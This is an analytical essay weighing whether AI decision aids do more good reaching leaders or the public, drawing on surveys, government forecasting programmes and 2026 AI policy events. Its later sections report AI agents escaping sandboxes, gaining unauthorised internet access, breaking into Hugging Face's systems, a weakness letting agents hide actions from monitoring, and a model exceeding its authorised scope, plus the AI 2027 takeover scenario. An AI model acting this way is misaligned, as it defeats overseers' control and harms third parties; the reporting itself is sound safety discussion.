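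Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. Perplexity, another AI system, agreed with about four-fifths of a sample of Grok's verdicts. So people who doubt a post seem to be wrong about half the time, and they need a tool to confirm true claims as much as to expose false ones. Under its rules, X's Community Notes never shows ordinary readers a note that confirms a post, though volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts.

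Notes that correct a post are rare too. Of the 29,294 questioned posts that Wack and Warren matched with Community Notes, 4,565 had received a note of some kind and 968 (3.3%) displayed one. AI systems could write far more notes than volunteers do. But if an AI system wrote a note for every questioned post, and the same proportion of posts with notes displayed one (968 out of 4,565, or 21%), four posts in five would still show no note. That estimate is optimistic, because about half of the posts were probably accurate and volunteers would have over six times as many posts with notes to assess. Forethought's proposal to predict readers' ratings would ease the shortage of raters, but X would also have to change its rule to help with accurate posts.

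### Analysts who look ahead for governments and companies

The best figures on professional use come from strategic foresight, the work of exploring possible futures so that an organisation can prepare for them, which is close to what Forethought calls scenario planning. For *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), the World Economic Forum and OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts from 55 countries in mid-2025. Two-thirds already used AI in their work. Of those, 69% used it to analyse trends and 63% to develop scenarios, so about 42% of all the experts were building scenarios with AI.

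These people are mostly intermediaries, who write the briefings that ministers and executives read. They came from three professional networks, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the 42% is probably high for government and corporate analysts in general, although it is more than a year old.

The experts mainly valued AI for its speed. When they described its benefits, 39% of the answers concerned time saved and 7% concerned better quality or broader scope. Some who used AI only for simple research tasks estimated a gain in speed of 10% to 15%. These figures are self-reported and don't measure whether the scenarios were better or led to better decisions. Faster work might improve decisions by giving analysts more time to think, or it might just produce more reports.

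As with the news, users were much more positive than non-users. Of those who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who had not. This doesn't prove that AI works, since people who think it useless may have stopped using it or never started.

Frontier Tech's *LLMs to improve decision making in development* describes what 12 staff at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office wanted from an AI assistant. The Frontier Technologies Hub, which tests new technology with the department, asked them how they use evidence. They complained that it is hard to find the right documents and impossible to read them all. They also described pressure to deliver quickly, which encourages "policy-based evidence", or looking for evidence to support a decision already made.

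The staff asked for help with surveying the department's programmes, extracting lessons from documents and adapting summaries for different readers. They also wanted a "critical friend" to challenge assumptions and find weak points in a plan. The developers sensibly started with surveying and extracting, because those tasks came up every day and the results were easier to check, but this postponed the critical friend, the function most likely to correct a serious mistake. The staff warned that an AI assistant could make "policy-based evidence" worse by making it easier to find support for an entrenched view. The same selective use of advice did a lot of damage in the invented example of the laboratory executive.

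### Who brings a tool into an organisation

Forethought expects organisations to be the first to adopt demanding tools, but only where someone inside is willing to push for them. A tool that would benefit the whole organisation can still fail if no particular person or group gains from backing it. Forethought advises builders to work out who might push for the tool and what would make them want it.

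General chatbots have spread without much help of this kind. Half of American adults use one, and 38% of those with jobs use one for work. Even among foresight experts, 51% relied on off-the-shelf products, which an employee can often open in a browser. Forethought's account fits more demanding tools better, since someone has to commission a customised system, pay for it and defend it when it makes an embarrassing mistake. Among the experts, 12% used customised systems and 32% used a mixture, and the World Economic Forum and the OECD describe the full integration of AI into foresight work as very rare.

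The differences between sectors also fit the idea that champions matter and that companies have more of them. Experts in government, universities and civil society reported resistance from leaders or stakeholders, while those in private companies did not. In the private sector, 93% said they had the skills to use AI for foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector. But a similar pattern would appear if companies hire more technical staff or have fewer rules to follow. A better test would compare organisations with and without a champion, or follow what happens to a tool after its champion leaves.

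If Forethought is right, the need for a champion may affect which tools get adopted as well as how many. A head of department gains quickly from software that does a week's searching in ten minutes, but she has less reason to stake her reputation on software that finds fault with a plan she has already announced. The tools that spread most easily inside a ministry or a laboratory may therefore be the ones least likely to prevent an unforced error. A possible solution is a champion whose job is to find fault, such as an auditor or the head of a safety team, who would welcome a critical tool but might have less power to make others use it.

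DellaVigna and colleagues found that existing routines had an advantage in American cities, and this may also help people who champion AI tools. Adding an AI critique to a review that already takes place is less risky for them than setting up a new procedure. Colleagues can ignore the critique without conflict, though they may ignore it every time.

### Secrecy, time and money

Much of what decision-makers need to think about is secret, a barrier that voters mostly don't face. Some of the public-sector foresight experts worked under data security and confidentiality restrictions, and the World Economic Forum and OECD report that the lack of clear guidelines on AI made this harder. This is a serious problem for a deep-briefing tool, which depends on private papers. A minister preparing to negotiate with another state can't put the negotiating position into a public chatbot, and without it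 the advice will be generic.

A government can run a model inside its own secure systems, but it must choose a supplier, test the product and keep it up to date. A better general model may come out before the purchase is complete. The foresight experts said it was hard to keep up with the best available tools even without those delays. Officials also remain answerable for decisions they base on a tool's advice, so a cautious department has a reason to wait until others have tried it.

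The British officials wanted AI because they were too busy to read everything, but the same lack of time can keep people from learning a new tool. An analyst may not mind the time a strategic tool takes, because producing analysis is their job, whereas a minister will probably keep asking the analyst instead of using the tool.

Cost, by contrast, favours a small audience. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, but they are only about one in twelve of its weekly users, so a public tool would probably have to be free or nearly free. Suppose a thorough analysis, with hundreds of simulated scenarios, costs $10 to run. Giving one to each of 200 leaders every day for a year would cost $730,000. Giving one a year to each of 100 million citizens would cost $1 billion. A funder with a few million dollars could give leaders the best analysis AI can produce, but for the public would have to choose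 something much cheaper or share each analysis among many readers.

### How many people ask AI about catastrophic risk

None of these surveys asked about AI catastrophe, so any estimate of how many people use chatbots to think about it has to start from a broader figure. Pew's finding that 13% of American adults get news from chatbots is a reasonable starting point. If one in ten of them has used a chatbot to think about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, that is 1.3% of adults, or about 3.5 million people. One in fifty would be 0.26% of adults, and half would be 6.5%. These proportions are guesses. Heavy news coverage of AI favours a higher figure, but people's low interest in election information, even in the weeks before an election, favours a lower one.

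Even an exact weekly count of prompts about AI risk would leave a fifty-fold range for the number of people who ask about it over a year. For example, OpenAI's *A Different Path on Local News* says that ChatGPT receives about a million prompts a week about local news. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is at most one user in 1,200 in any given week. Over a year, it would be about 4% of users if different people asked each week, but less than 0.1% if the same people asked every week. Questions about AI risk may be more or less common than questions about local news.

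The estimate for key decision-makers is even less certain, because these surveys don't single out ministers, legislators or the heads of laboratories. Frontier laboratories publish figures on how much of their code and research their own models produce, but those figures are self-reported and measure output, not whether leaders use AI to make decisions. A laboratory could have AI write nearly all of its code and still decide on a release without consulting it. Similarly, safety researchers may use AI all day to run experiments without asking whether they are studying the right danger. To fill the gap, a laboratory would have to disclose whether its leaders asked an AI system for advice before a release and whether the advice changed anything.

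Rough limits are still possible. The foresight experts' 42% is a plausible upper limit, since scenario work is their profession and ministers have less time for it. The 2.3% of legislators who opened the dashboard in one of Kalla and Porter's experiments can serve as a lower limit. A figure of about 10% lies between the two.

The next table puts these figures into the earlier illustration, with 200 leaders, 100 million citizens, and judgement shifts of 10% and 5%.

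| Assumption | Uptake among leaders | Uptake among citizens | Influence a leader needs, relative to a citizen, for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to reaching leaders | 42% | 0.26% | 1,500 |
| Middle | 10% | 1.3% | 32,500 |
| Most favourable to reaching citizens | 2.3% | 6.5% | 707,000 |

The middle estimate is about three times more favourable to leaders than the original 100,000, but the range spans a factor of more than 450. Pew or the Reuters Institute could cheaply narrow the range for citizens by adding a question to a survey. Leaders would be harder to survey because there are few of them and some would not want to say whether they had consulted a chatbot about a matter of state.

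All these figures describe the use of existing AI tools, and a new specialised tool would start with no users in either audience. The foresight experts most often named Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Pew's respondents named some of the same platforms. A developer who improved how a popular chatbot answers questions about AI risk would therefore reach both voters and analysts without persuading anyone to adopt a new tool. But few organisations can do this, and most of those that can are frontier AI developers.

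## What happened when forecasts were offered to decision-makers

Probability forecasting is the reasoning tool that governments have tried for longest. Since 2010, American and British agencies have asked crowds of people to estimate how likely events are and offered the results to analysts and policymakers. These programmes reached officials, who are hard to survey, and they show how much officials use a tool that is accurate, free and already on their own network. But the forecasters were human, so the programmes can't show how officials respond to AI.

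### A tournament and a market

Someone writes a question that events will settle, such as whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and forecasters answer with a probability. The organisers later grade each answer, usually with the Brier score:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

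A prediction market combines a crowd's forecasts through trading. If an option that pays $1 when an event happens sells for $0.60, the traders think the event is about 60% likely. In a prediction poll, people submit their probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them.

From 2010 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to get the most accurate forecasts out of polls. The Mitre Corporation ran a control group that took a plain average of its members' forecasts. In the first year, one team beat the plain average by about 57%, a member of that team told the Los Angeles Times (2012).

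The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the project trained its forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened before, and had them work in teams. Most importantly, the project identified the people with the best records, whom it called superforecasters, and gave their answers extra weight.

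The prediction market ran on the agencies' classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, trading points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, but *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on their article, disputes that conclusion. Such comparisons are difficult because traditional reports often use words such as "likely", and someone has to decide what probability each word meant. The evidence for the polls is stronger, since they beat both the control group and the market.

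### What became of the programmes

Almost nobody used the market's forecasts. One person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates cited the market during its existence, or one citation for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. None of the interviewees knew of a finished report that drew on prediction polls, although the Good Judgment Project's training module circulated among analysts.

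If the agencies had produced only 1,000 finished reports a year, two citations a year would mean that 0.2% of reports cited the market. In the less successful of Kalla and Porter's experiments, 2.3% of US legislators opened the dashboard, which is more than ten times that rate. The comparison is rough, because many reports must have covered subjects the market had no questions about, and an analyst can read a forecast without citing it.

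The market also had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods, not run a mature system. The funding ran out in 2020.

The British government's internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries by February 2023. That month INFER (2023), an American programme, announced that the two would ask their forecasters the same questions about science and technology and compare the answers. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was asking suppliers about off-the-shelf software for crowd forecasting. By 2026 the government had closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar, according to a former Treasury adviser who posts online as JamesN and runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting.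 There seems to be no public evaluation of what Cosmic Bazaar achieved.

INFER began at Georgetown University as Foretell, then moved to the University of Maryland and later to RAND, a policy research organisation. RAND relaunched it in September 2024, hoping to build the world's leading crowd-forecasting operation on US policy questions (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, 2024). RAND's president put a two-year, $3.4 million gift, awarded in August 2024, towards the platform (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*). RAND still had this ambition in May 2025 (RAND, 2025), but it has since shut the platform down.

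In the archive, the RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people and 183,752 written explanations, or about nine for every ten forecasts. The programme ended even though its forecasters gave reasons, which crowd forecasts are often criticised for lacking.

### Why officials ignored them

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals why the American tools had so little effect. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser, with a median of 12 years in government. Many gave more than one explanation.

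| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office had the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and their readers did not know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to experiment |
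| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

The researchers found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so these people at least knew the tools existed. Other officials probably knew less about the tools and were less interested in them.

Some analysts had reasons to dislike the tools. A prediction market gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's and records who was wrong. One interviewee could understand why mid-level officials "would be very apprehensive about this". A forecasting tool for the public doesn't threaten its users' careers in this way.

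The interviewees mostly agreed that the remedy was a senior champion, preferably one who controls a budget. One thought that putting crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief would make other offices want to use them. Another thought that a few stories of a forecast changing a top-level decision would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy. If that's right, the benchmarks AI developers compete on may do little to convince a ministry.

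Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. This would build the forecast into an existing routine, an approach that worked for the American cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

### Percentages and scenarios

According to one interviewee, most high-stakes choices in foreign policy don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, and a simple rule shows when. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*. Ignoring everything else, it is worth taking if

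*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

If delaying a model's release costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $50 billion, delay is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 2%. A leader who believes the chance is 20% should delay, and should still delay after learning that it is really 40%. But learning that the chance is 5% rather than 1% would change the decision.

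A track record helps least when probabilities are small. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 82% if the first forecaster is right and 36% if the second is. If none happens, the leader would have only weak grounds for preferring either forecaster.

JamesN, who worked on the British Treasury's response to the war in Ukraine, thinks forecasters answer precise questions that decision-makers haven't asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. He says that people who build AI forecasting tools, including some in government, keep finding that their users want help identifying the right question more than they want a probability. A raw percentage may not reach a minister, because the private office or a senior official will send the document back as too technical.

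He still thinks numbers are useful in discussions among advisers. Two people can both call an outcome "likely" and never notice that they disagree, but if one says 45% and the other 85%, they have to explain themselves. He considers a better-reasoned memo a success even if the final advice doesn't change. That is a generous standard, since a memo that leads to the same decision hasn't reduced any risk on that occasion. The Swift Centre has also opened a competition to turn its forecasts about AI into advice with options for a particular decision-maker.

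These complaints may mean that leaders think in scenarios rather than percentages. The interviews are consistent with this but don't prove it. One interviewee had seen readers of intelligence struggle to interpret a probability when they didn't know the logic behind it. A scenario provides that logic by describing causes, the order of events, and points where someone could have acted differently.

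A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has an 11% chance of happening. Readers who find every step plausible may think the ending is much likelier than that. Several scenarios, each with a rough probability, would mislead them less.

AI could write such scenarios cheaply, and Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposed "scenario planning on tap". A reader with experience in strategic foresight objected in a comment that much of the value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future, and that people may never read the resulting document. Leaders who leave the exercise to AI could lose the skill of imagining possible futures and feel less close to the people who will live in them. They might also see fewer options, because people with unwritten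 knowledge of the situation would no longer take part.

This objection matters more for decision-makers than for the public. A ministry might lose something by replacing its scenario workshops with an AI report, but most citizens have never attended such a workshop and would lose nothing. A ministry could also use an AI system to prepare material for its workshops instead of replacing them. The reader expected workshops to improve decisions but offered no measurements of how much they do.

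### The funding dispute of 2026

Much of the philanthropic money for forecasting has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had a Forecasting Fund that granted $15.9 million in 2025, by one forum user's count. On 30 March 2026 Coefficient Giving made the fund inactive, though it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for AI. This may be more a reorganisation than a judgement on forecasting, but forecasting projects now presumably have to compete for funding with other ways of making AI go well.

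Soon afterwards, a forecaster who had held first place on the prediction site Manifold for about a year argued in a forum post that the movement should stop funding forecasting, on which he estimated it had spent nearly $100 million. He thought supporters had started with a tool they liked, then looked for a problem it could solve. In his view, supporters of other causes could cite hens freed from cages or families protected from malaria, but supporters of forecasting had no comparable list of better decisions. He suspected that forecasting survived because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

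The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, replied that the institute had informed frontier AI companies' decisions about their scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will require as its models become more capable. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. He couldn't give details of most of this work because it was confidential.

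The clearest public example involves a funder, Coefficient Giving. The institute ran a tournament in which forecasters expected models to reach the top of most existing AI tests within a few years, and thought that this progress would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better tests and cited the tournament. The institute says it was told that the forecasts played a part in that decision. But nobody has shown that the funder would have decided otherwise without them, and a philanthropic foundation that already uses forecasts is probably much easier to influence than a ministry.

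Critics made the same point about the confidential cases, arguing that a company may cite a forecast to support a policy it would have adopted anyway. One commenter said the forecasters' advice might have made the companies' policies worse, because superforecasters in the same tournament had put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which he considered absurdly low. The institute's work with companies has mostly concerned biological weapons and cyberattacks, where its chief executive says superforecasters and specialists have largely agreed.

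The chief executive has an obvious interest in the answer, as he acknowledged. The institute asks its funders to judge the value of its case studies, which is better than no check, but the funders also have a stake in having chosen well. Another researcher with a forecasting platform offered to describe cases privately to an outside observer, but conceded that the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasts would do nothing substantive with them. If officials wrote down what they intended to do before they saw a forecast, an observer could compare those plans with what they did afterwards. If nearly all of them kept to their plans, confidentiality wouldn't be hiding many cases where a forecast changed a decision.

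On the evidence so far, the critic is right that there is little public proof, but that is also what one would expect if some of the confidential claims were true. The failure of the American market is more informative because the interviewees had seen from the inside how little analysts and officials used it.

### Whether AI forecasters will do better

In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects AI forecasters to catch on where human ones didn't, because they can be tested numerically and will eventually be clearly better than experts. He wants systems to start building a public record early, so that people can judge how far to trust them when the stakes are higher. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute says AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster. Officials could then ask their exact question, upload confidential documents and read a full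 explanation. They could also ask how much each of several safeguards would reduce a risk, a type of question that prediction markets handle badly.

These advantages address some of the complaints in the interviews. An AI forecaster can explain its reasoning and work on whatever the minister is deciding that week. It might be less threatening than a market, because the errors on record would be its own and not the analyst's. But introducing one wouldn't make any office responsible for using it, and an analyst whose reports repeatedly disagreed with it could still look bad. AI companies seem a more promising audience than ministries, since their leaders tend to be comfortable with numbers, but they would still have commercial reasons to ignore an unwelcome forecast.

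Accuracy is no longer the main obstacle, at least on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives people and AI models the same questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 on a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better. Those scores are equivalent to always giving the actual outcome a probability of 72% and 68% respectively. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued, so the best models are probably close now.

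A difference of four points would hardly matter to the officials JamesN describes. It is also unclear how far the comparison applies to catastrophic risk, where even the best human forecasters may be a poor standard. The institute's chief executive has been unimpressed by experts' and superforecasters' predictions about AI progress, which they have often underestimated.

### A scenario that reached the vice president

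*AI 2027* took almost the opposite approach from the intelligence market. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with the writer Scott Alexander and three others, on a website open to anyone. It describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and how the United States and China might race. In one ending, the race continues and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the leading American company slows down and humans keep control, though only a small group of them holds power.

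The team based the story on forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played out the events. The discussion that the foresight practitioner wanted to protect therefore took place before publication, and readers got a result they could read in an evening.

*AI 2027* reached Vice President JD Vance within weeks of its publication. Ross Douthat, a columnist at *The New York Times*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, on his podcast, and in May 2025 Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. The free public document reached Vance through an intermediary, without any programme having to recruit him as a user, while forecasts written for officials on a classified network went mostly unread.

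Vance himself confirmed that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Even a better-informed leader still faces this incentive problem in a race, and the scenario describes that race at length. The administration's AI plan, published two months later, was titled *Winning the Race*. There is no public evidence that the scenario changed a decision, and a reader could conclude from it either that the country should slow down or that it should hurry.

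AI 2027 is a single success, and nobody counts the scenarios that officials never opened. Kokotajlo had unusual credibility because he had left a frontier AI lab over its approach to safety, and he published when AI was already in the news. An AI system that could write a thousand such scenarios a day wouldn't have his reputation, and a vice president would have less reason to pick any one of them.

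## Whose judgement has moved AI policy so far

Influence per person is the hardest quantity in the formula to measure, because nobody can rerun a year of politics with one better-informed voter or executive. Two kinds of evidence give a rough guide. Political scientists have compared policy outcomes on nearly 1,800 questions with what different groups of Americans wanted, and in 2026 several decisions about AI became public in enough detail to show who made them.

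### Whether policy follows the average voter

The best-known study is discouraging for anyone hoping to lower risk through the public. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared 1,779 policy outcomes with the preferences of average citizens, economic elites and interest groups. They found that economic elites and organised business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens and mass-based groups had little or none.

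"Independent" influence here means a group's influence after a statistical model controls for what the other groups wanted. If policy follows the affluent, and the affluent usually want what everyone else wants, average citizens will often get the policies they want without having any independent influence.

The two groups do mostly agree. According to a commentary from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, the correlation between middle-income and upper-income preferences in this data is 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between either group's preferences and whether a policy changed is only around 0.20. When two groups agree so closely, a model struggles to work out whose wishes counted. In a model with only these two groups, the middle group's independent influence is

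(*m* − *r* × *a*) / (1 − *r*²)

where *m* and *a* are the correlations of middle-income and affluent preferences with policy, and *r* is the correlation between the two groups. If *m* and *a* are both 0.20, each group's influence is 0.11. If *a* is 0.22 and *m* is 0.18, the affluent group's influence is 0.20 and the middle group's is 0.02. Gilens and Page's model also included interest groups, and these last two correlations are invented, but they show how a tiny difference in the data can look like a near-monopoly on power.

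Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, looked instead at cases where the rich and the middle class wanted opposite things. There were only 185, according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. The rich got their way in 53% of them and the middle class in 47%. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real advantage, since plausible win rates for the rich run from about 46% to 60%.

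*Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* adds that the groups can differ in how strongly they support a policy and still rank policies in the same order. Suppose 70% of middle earners support one rule and 40% support another, while 55% and 25% of the affluent do. A government that adopted the more popular rule would make the same choice whichever group it listened to. People with strong party loyalties have much more to lose, because their rankings do differ.

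Page has replied that multi-millionaires and billionaires want quite different policies from average people, according to the University of Michigan's CPS Blog. The "affluent" in the data are people around the 90th percentile of income, including many dentists and middle managers. The founders of frontier laboratories and their investors are much richer, and some of them are spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political network supported by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025 (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties.

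None of this research covers decisions that companies make for themselves, such as whether to release a model. The public can influence those decisions only through laws, markets or a company's fear for its reputation.

### What politicians think voters want

Voters also lose influence when politicians misjudge their views. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American politicians about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. In both 2012 and 2014, politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. Pilet et al. (2023) found the same bias in most of the 866 representatives they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

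Newer research suggests a simpler explanation. In the Niskanen Center interview *Elites Misperceive the Public*, a researcher described a large "false consensus effect", in which elites believe that the public thinks what they do. The research gave less support to a general conservative bias. The two explanations predict different mistakes about AI. Under false consensus, an official who wants to race China would assume that voters do too, and an official who wants a pause would assume that voters want one.

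Researchers' attempts to correct this error have not been encouraging, even though it looks like an ideal job for an AI reasoning tool because polls can check the fact in question. Kalla and Porter's dashboard of constituents' opinions did not make legislators more accurate. In *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, officials prompted to avoid projecting their views onto voters did so less but were no better at identifying what the majority wanted.

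### What Americans want done about AI

Polls in the autumn of 2026 leave little doubt about the general direction of American opinion.

| Subject of the question | Answers | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | AP-NORC, September |
| How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important | AP-NORC, September |
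| The amount of AI regulation | 66% want more, 12% want less | Navigator Research, October |
| AI's effect on society | 57% bad, 42% good | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October |
| The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October |

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults for its poll, which has a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The regulation figures come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a Democratic-aligned project that also advises on political messaging, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. However, a University of Southern California survey from the day before the midterm elections also found a majority for more regulation (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the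 Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

Party loyalty matters less on AI than on most subjects. Majorities of both parties support more regulation (74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans) and say AI is developing too fast (76% and 54%), though the gap is wider on the second question. If policy can most easily fail partisans, as the research on relative support suggests, politicians could please those on both sides with AI policy.

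The answers about extinction are harder to interpret, because one person may use "high risk" to mean a 2% chance and another a 60% chance. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports these answers, and also that 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. A tool that helped people reach a well-founded estimate might therefore calm some of them, so better public reasoning wouldn't necessarily increase support for strict rules.

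It is also unclear how much room a tool has to move public opinion in the direction its funders hope for. Two-thirds of Americans, and 62% of frequent AI users, already want more regulation. The public's influence may depend less on changing that opinion than on how much people care about it.

### How much voters care

Politicians have more reason to follow public opinion on an issue that decides votes than on one that people mention only when a pollster asks. Where AI ranks among issues depends almost entirely on the poll question.

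| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| What drove people's vote, in a Republican firm's poll after the midterms | AI 1%, the lowest of the options |
| The five issues the president and Congress should focus on | AI 21%, inflation and the cost of living 61%, jobs and the economy 44% |
| Whether data centres were a major factor in a person's vote | Over half say yes |

The first figure comes from Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal ran the poll, and the last from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A voter can truthfully give all three answers. They may choose a candidate because of grocery prices, rank AI fifth among their priorities, and still call data centres a major factor because that question doesn't force a choice. The strictest measure is probably the best guide to what a politician fears. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named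 the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for everything else.

However, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues is rising fast. It was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The faster rise since August followed a summer of security failures at AI laboratories and public warnings from their leaders, so events and news coverage probably raised concern far more than any reasoning tool could have. A tool might matter more after such an event, when millions of people want to know what happened.

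Even voters who care a lot may not know whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. An honest comparison of candidates could help voters see a difference they had missed, but only if one exists. A network that supports friendly candidates in both parties has an obvious interest in keeping such differences small.

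### OpenAI's pause and the model it held back

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI disclosed the resumption three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about moving a model from one stage to the next, and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The members of these two bodies and the company's senior managers are a very small group.

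The events behind the pause look like one of Finnveden's unforced errors. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI now says the incident showed why it should not rely only on sandboxes, the closed environments in which it trains and tests models. Its staff had trusted the sandbox too much, and better information about it might have prevented the break-in.

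Some of that information could be obtained. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several new weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

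AI also helped directly. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found flaws the company hadn't known about. This is strong evidence for giving AI tools to a laboratory's safety researchers, because the findings changed what people with power over a dangerous system believed about it. But an agent either gets out or doesn't, so its findings are easy to check, whereas nobody can quickly check an AI's advice on whether the company should be training such a model at all.

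OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October. It says it needed more time to meet its safety standards. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) covered the decision in late September, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On this account, a few executives received unwelcome test results and acted on them at some commercial cost. This suggests that companies don't always put competition first, at least when the evidence concerns their own product and they have just had an embarrassing accident.

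Nobody outside OpenAI can say which of those two conditions mattered more. If the test results were enough to make the company act, better information for leaders is valuable in ordinary times too. If it acted mainly because another accident would have been disastrous for its reputation, some of the credit belongs to the customers, journalists and officials whose reactions it feared, and to the public that influences them.

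### A call to slow down and a voluntary accord

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that the essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. A company can let evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, but slowing down alone could hand them the lead. The leaders had already concluded that the pace was dangerous. The remaining obstacle was agreement, so a tool that sharpened their view of the danger would have added little.

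President Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". If he thinks the danger is imaginary, a trusted adviser with good evidence might change his mind. If he thinks the danger is real but that losing to China would be worse, he needs a way to verify that China has slowed down too. Vice President Vance gave the second kind of answer after reading *AI 2027*, so at least one person near the top had the information and still faced the same incentive.

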